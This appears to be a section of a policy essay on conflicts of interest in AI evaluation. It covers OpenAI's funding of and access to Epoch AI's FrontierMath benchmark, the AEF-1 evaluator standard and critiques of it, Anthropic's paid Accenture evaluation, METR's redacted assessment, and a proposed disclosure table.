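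Epoch AI may not have had $4.5 million to spare, since grants often have to last several years and it was about to hire more people. If it had spent its reserves on one benchmark, it might have had to cancel other research, so it was reasonable to look for a sponsor. But this only shows that Epoch AI had to choose between taking OpenAI's money and giving up some of its other plans, not that FrontierMath could not have existed without OpenAI. The case for needing a developer's money is even weaker today, because Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI another $22.7 million in October 2026, about twenty times the high estimate.

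Epoch AI also didn't need to replace all of OpenAI's payment to keep the items. Suppose the 300 problems cost $403,000, as in the middle estimate, and OpenAI would have paid only $250,000 for a test whose questions it never saw. Epoch AI would then have had to find $153,000 elsewhere. In January 2025, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI employee, gave Epoch AI $200,000 towards a pilot for a different benchmark.

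## What disclosure and independence rules require, and what critics say they miss

Developers will probably keep paying for hard tests, so people who rely on the scores need to know the terms of the funding. Epoch AI made some promises about openness in January 2025, and a group of evaluators has since written a common standard, AEF-1, for tests that claim to be independent. These rules deal fairly well with undisclosed funding but do much less about developers having the test questions or evaluators hoping to be invited back.

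### Epoch AI's promises and its current notice

In the January apology, Besiroglu said Epoch AI would try to give contributors to future projects clearer information at the outset about funding, data access and the purpose of the work. Epoch AI seems to have done this since, in the Tier 4 invitation and on the Open Problems page.

Readers of the scores get less detail. The notice on Epoch AI's page for the corrected Tier 4 describes OpenAI's exclusive access only as covering "a subset". Readers can't tell how large that subset is unless they follow the link to the conflict of interest statement. In Epoch AI's last published counts, OpenAI had 94% of the private problem statements and 78% of the private solutions.

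The June 2026 correction can't have changed those shares much. Epoch AI removed five problems from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4, leaving 285 and 41 private ones. If OpenAI's access hasn't otherwise changed, it has all 285 statements in Tiers 1–3 and 21 to 28 in Tier 4, depending on which problems were removed, or 94% to 96% of all the private statements. On the same assumption, it has 78% to 81% of the solutions, although some of its copies may be the old, faulty versions. Disclosing that OpenAI has "nearly all the questions and about four fifths of the answers" would be much more informative than disclosing that it has "a subset".

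Epoch AI was more forthcoming in its posts about new records by OpenAI's models, where it gave exact counts and scored the withheld problems separately. Exact counts are valuable because readers can calculate with them. Suppose a developer has a share a of the answers and its model scores s. Even if the model memorised every one of those answers, it must have solved at least

(s − a) / (1 − a)

of the remaining problems, or none if s is smaller than a.

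On the corrected Tier 4, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems. OpenAI has the answers to at most 28 of them, so the model must have solved at least 12 of the other 13, or 92%. Memorising the answers OpenAI has can't explain the result on those 13, as long as OpenAI had no access to the withheld problems. For o3's score of 25.2% in December 2024, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero, because OpenAI marked that test itself and so must have had all the answers.

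### What AEF-1 asks of an evaluator

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum, which has twelve member organisations. One member, SecureBio, tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons. SecureBio helped write the standard and has explained how it applies each part to its own work.

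SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no money from others. It discloses which arrangement it used in every public report, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. So a developer can pay for its own evaluation under AEF-1, as long as the payment is disclosed and the contract doesn't cut the evaluator's pay for a bad result.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the company whose system is being tested from having "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity stakes. It also includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation is employed by the developer or a direct competitor.

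Access in AEF-1 mostly means the evaluator's access to the model. SecureBio asks for versions close to the one the company will release, and for versions without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone bypassed them. If SecureBio gets too little access to judge a risk, it has to say so in its public report. In the FrontierMath dispute, people worried instead about the developer's access to the test.

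SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and text of its reports. The developer sees the report before publication and may point out confidential business information, but it can't remove a result for being unflattering. If SecureBio leaves something out, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions.

FrontierMath would now do fairly well under these clauses. OpenAI has no known control over Epoch AI, the contract gives Epoch AI the right to publish any model's results, and the funding is public. The arrangement would have failed in November 2024 because it was secret. But OpenAI still has roughly the same privileged access to the original problems, and the parts of AEF-1 that SecureBio describes would not prevent this.

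SecureBio has added its own rules to cover this:

- It keeps some test items from every outside organisation, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest.
- It runs its other private tests on developers' behalf and doesn't give them the solutions or scoring information.
- It reports only overall scores, so that developers can't work on particular items.
- It forbids developers to train on any part of its tests, and puts canary strings in them.

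If Epoch AI had followed SecureBio's rules, OpenAI would not have received any of the 237 private solutions it had for Tiers 1–3. SecureBio has an extra reason to be strict, because answers to questions about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous. But its rules show that an evaluator can work with leading developers without giving them the answers. SecureBio has tested unreleased models from companies including OpenAI.

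### Conflicts that the checklist would miss

In November 2026 the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published a blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), about who funds the Forum's members. Some people involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and he wrote *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) about what he considered its loopholes. He notes that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the widely used policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one. He also complains that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI and that it leaves out the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

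Bak-Coleman's main example is a fictional evaluator who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves. He then sets up an organisation to evaluate the company, with money from a charity belonging to their father, who has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

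#### Past and future jobs

Bak-Coleman is right that the employment question covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation. An evaluator who left the company last month, or starts there next month, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

He gives three real cases. One researcher consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety documentation for GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the model. Another left OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. That report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. A third person was working on METR's assessment of Anthropic in late 2026 while discussing a job there, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

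The last case is less damning than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman took it from the disclosures section of METR's own report. METR disclosed the talks even though the employment question didn't require it. Section 2.4 also requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts in general, and a pending job offer is obviously relevant. The standard covers such cases in principle, but it leaves evaluators to decide what counts, and people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. The Forum could fix this by adding two questions, one about work for any AI developer in the past four years and one about talks over a future job. Evaluators with industry experience could still take part if they declared it.

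#### Control by a competitor

Section 2.2 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't mention the company's rivals. The standard therefore seems to allow OpenAI to control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, as long as the evaluator discloses any equity OpenAI holds in it. This omission is serious because a company can gain as much from a rival's bad result as from its own good one.

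The current example involves a much weaker tie. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, meaning outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them.

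He prefers the rule that two American heart associations use when they write medical guidelines. It treats a tie to a company as relevant if the company sells a competing product. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

The Forum has since gone further than AEF-1 in one respect. In September 2026 it published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, signed by more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that do this work, which on a natural reading includes rivals of the company under test. But it covers only embedded evaluators and is not binding. It was also not a reply to the critique, which came out two months later.

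#### Relatives and friends

Bak-Coleman objects that the standard is lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Shares owned by an evaluator's spouse are an obvious conflict, but the evaluator in his story gave his shares to a sister, and Bak-Coleman says no specific question would reveal that. As with job offers, the general duty to disclose should cover it, if the evaluator is honest and thinks to mention it.

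It is hard to say how far a rule on disclosing personal ties should reach. It could reasonably cover the financial interests of parents, siblings and anyone the evaluator lives with, and ask only a general question about friendships. AI is a small field, and many people in it have friends at the leading companies, so listing every friendship would be intrusive and of little use to readers.

#### The next invitation

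An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. Disclosure forms can't capture this pressure very well, because the evaluator has nothing to declare except a worry about the future. Bak-Coleman concludes that the AEF-1 standard can't address it, and that is probably true of any standard that only evaluators sign.

In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits. It also wants funding that evaluators can count on even after they report unflattering findings. A developer could still choose a different evaluator next time and give an innocent reason.

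The problem is smaller for a benchmark like FrontierMath, because Epoch AI can buy access to a model once it is on sale and test it without an invitation, as it did with o3. A developer's leverage comes mainly from controlling access to unreleased models and offering future contracts, and Epoch AI has had several contracts with OpenAI.

#### Donors who invest in AI

Bak-Coleman's last charge is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In the first post, he describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between all three. He asks how people would feel if oil companies and their investors had the same relationship with the groups that inspect them.

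An evaluator usually knows who its donors are but may not know what they have invested in, so it can't always disclose those investments. A donor's investments are also a more remote influence than a contract with the company under test. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that they changed any finding, and says his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it. Following METR's own policy, he judges the conflicts by whether a reasonable outsider who knew their full details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

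By that test, some donors' holdings should be public. An evaluator could ask any donor that provides more than, say, a tenth of the evaluator's income to declare large stakes in AI companies, and publish the answer or the refusal. Epoch AI would mainly be asking Coefficient Giving.

### Anthropic pays Accenture openly

Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm, is a good test of what openness achieves. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes trying to provoke harmful behaviour from the models and testing their safeguards. Embedded evaluators are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model develop during training and check whether Anthropic keeps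 its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

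Nobody can complain of being misled about the fee, as they could with FrontierMath. But the fee is only one of Accenture's reasons to please Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other companies use its Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore damage Accenture's consulting business. Accenture also has a reason to be strict, since its other clients would be angry if it approved a model that later harmed them. However, those clients might not be able to trace the harm to a weak evaluation.

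The Forum published its open letter on the day Anthropic announced the deal. One of the letter's minimum conditions is that an embedded evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the company. Accenture appears to clearly fail this condition. The rule is sensible, though some signatories have an interest in it because they run evaluation organisations that might compete with Accenture for such work.

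The candour hasn't ended the doubts. A month later, Aswad (2026) was still asking in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

### An unpaid evaluator with most of its evidence redacted

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that refusing payment doesn't guarantee a full report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic, only free use of its models for the project. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

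Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

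The Forum's letter recommends allowing redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Much of what Anthropic removed may well qualify as intellectual property. But a right to redact anything that isn't already public is broader than the letter recommends, even if the company doesn't use all of it.

Epoch AI's position with FrontierMath was almost the reverse. It took OpenAI's money and gave OpenAI most of the answers, yet OpenAI couldn't stop it from publishing a disappointing score for o3. Readers therefore need to know who controls publication as well as who paid. They can allow for a conflict of interest when the evidence is published, but they can't assess evidence the developer has removed, even if the evaluator was independent.

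Some reformers want to change who chooses and pays evaluators, because disclosing these arrangements doesn't change the incentives they create. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) points out that AI companies either test their own systems or select the firms that do. Its proposed clearinghouse would handle accreditation and funding. If it also assigned the evaluators, they could publish harsh reports without risking future work. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that AI companies should have no seats on evaluators' boards. It would also extend outside testing from safety to every benchmark score a company reports when it releases a model. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed outside testing to announce o3's FrontierMath score.

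The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what qualifications and independence such evaluators should have. Because this concerns the people who run a test, a benchmark still needs to state separately whether a developer has a private copy of the test.

### A disclosure statement for FrontierMath

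*Audit Cards* (2025) reviews 28 earlier works on AI evaluation and provides a template and checklist for reporting the circumstances of a test, which a company can add to the documents it already publishes about a model. A statement for a benchmark can start from this template but be shorter, because it mainly has to cover funding, access to the items and the right to publish. The statement below describes FrontierMath as of early December 2026. Its access figures are the estimates from above, and an official version should replace them with exact counts.

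| Question | Answer for FrontierMath, Tiers 1–4 |
|---|---|
| Who paid for it? | OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and Nat Friedman for the pilot. Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 for improvements. Epoch AI's list of funders gives no amount for OpenAI. |
| Who owns the problems? | OpenAI owns the 300 it commissioned for Tiers 1–3. |
| Which developers have the private statements? | OpenAI has all 285 in Tiers 1–3 and 21 to 28 of the 41 in Tier 4. Epoch AI may not share them with rivals unless OpenAI agrees in writing. |
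| Which developers have the private solutions? | OpenAI has 232 to 237 in Tiers 1–3 and 21 to 28 in Tier 4. It is unclear whether it has the corrected versions. |
| Can a developer run the test on unfinished models? | OpenAI can, on its own copy. The published terms set no limit and mention no log. |
| Has the developer promised not to train on the items? | Yes, verbally, according to Epoch AI in January 2025. |
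| Has it used the scores to choose between model versions? | An OpenAI employee denied this for o1 and o3. The denial doesn't cover later models. |
| Who decides what to publish? | Epoch AI may publish its results for any model. OpenAI decides whether to publish its own runs. |
| Who ran the test? | This varies by score. OpenAI ran the test that gave o3 25.2% in December 2024, and Epoch AI ran the one that gave the released model about 10%. |
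| What other business does the evaluator have with developers? | In 2026, OpenAI also paid Epoch AI for a FrontierMath data audit and for the programs that check solutions to Open Problems. Google DeepMind and xAI have paid for evaluations. |
| What errors has the evaluator found? | Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. Scores from before and after that date are not comparable. |

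Epoch AI could supply the exact access counts from its own files, and could publish how much OpenAI paid if the contract allows it. Only OpenAI can say how it has used the problems since o3, and ideally it would do so in a signed and dated statement.

Few people will read a table this long before quoting a score, so each chart also needs a short notice. The one for FrontierMath could read: "OpenAI paid for this benchmark and has at least 94% of the private questions and 78% of the answers. No other developer has them."
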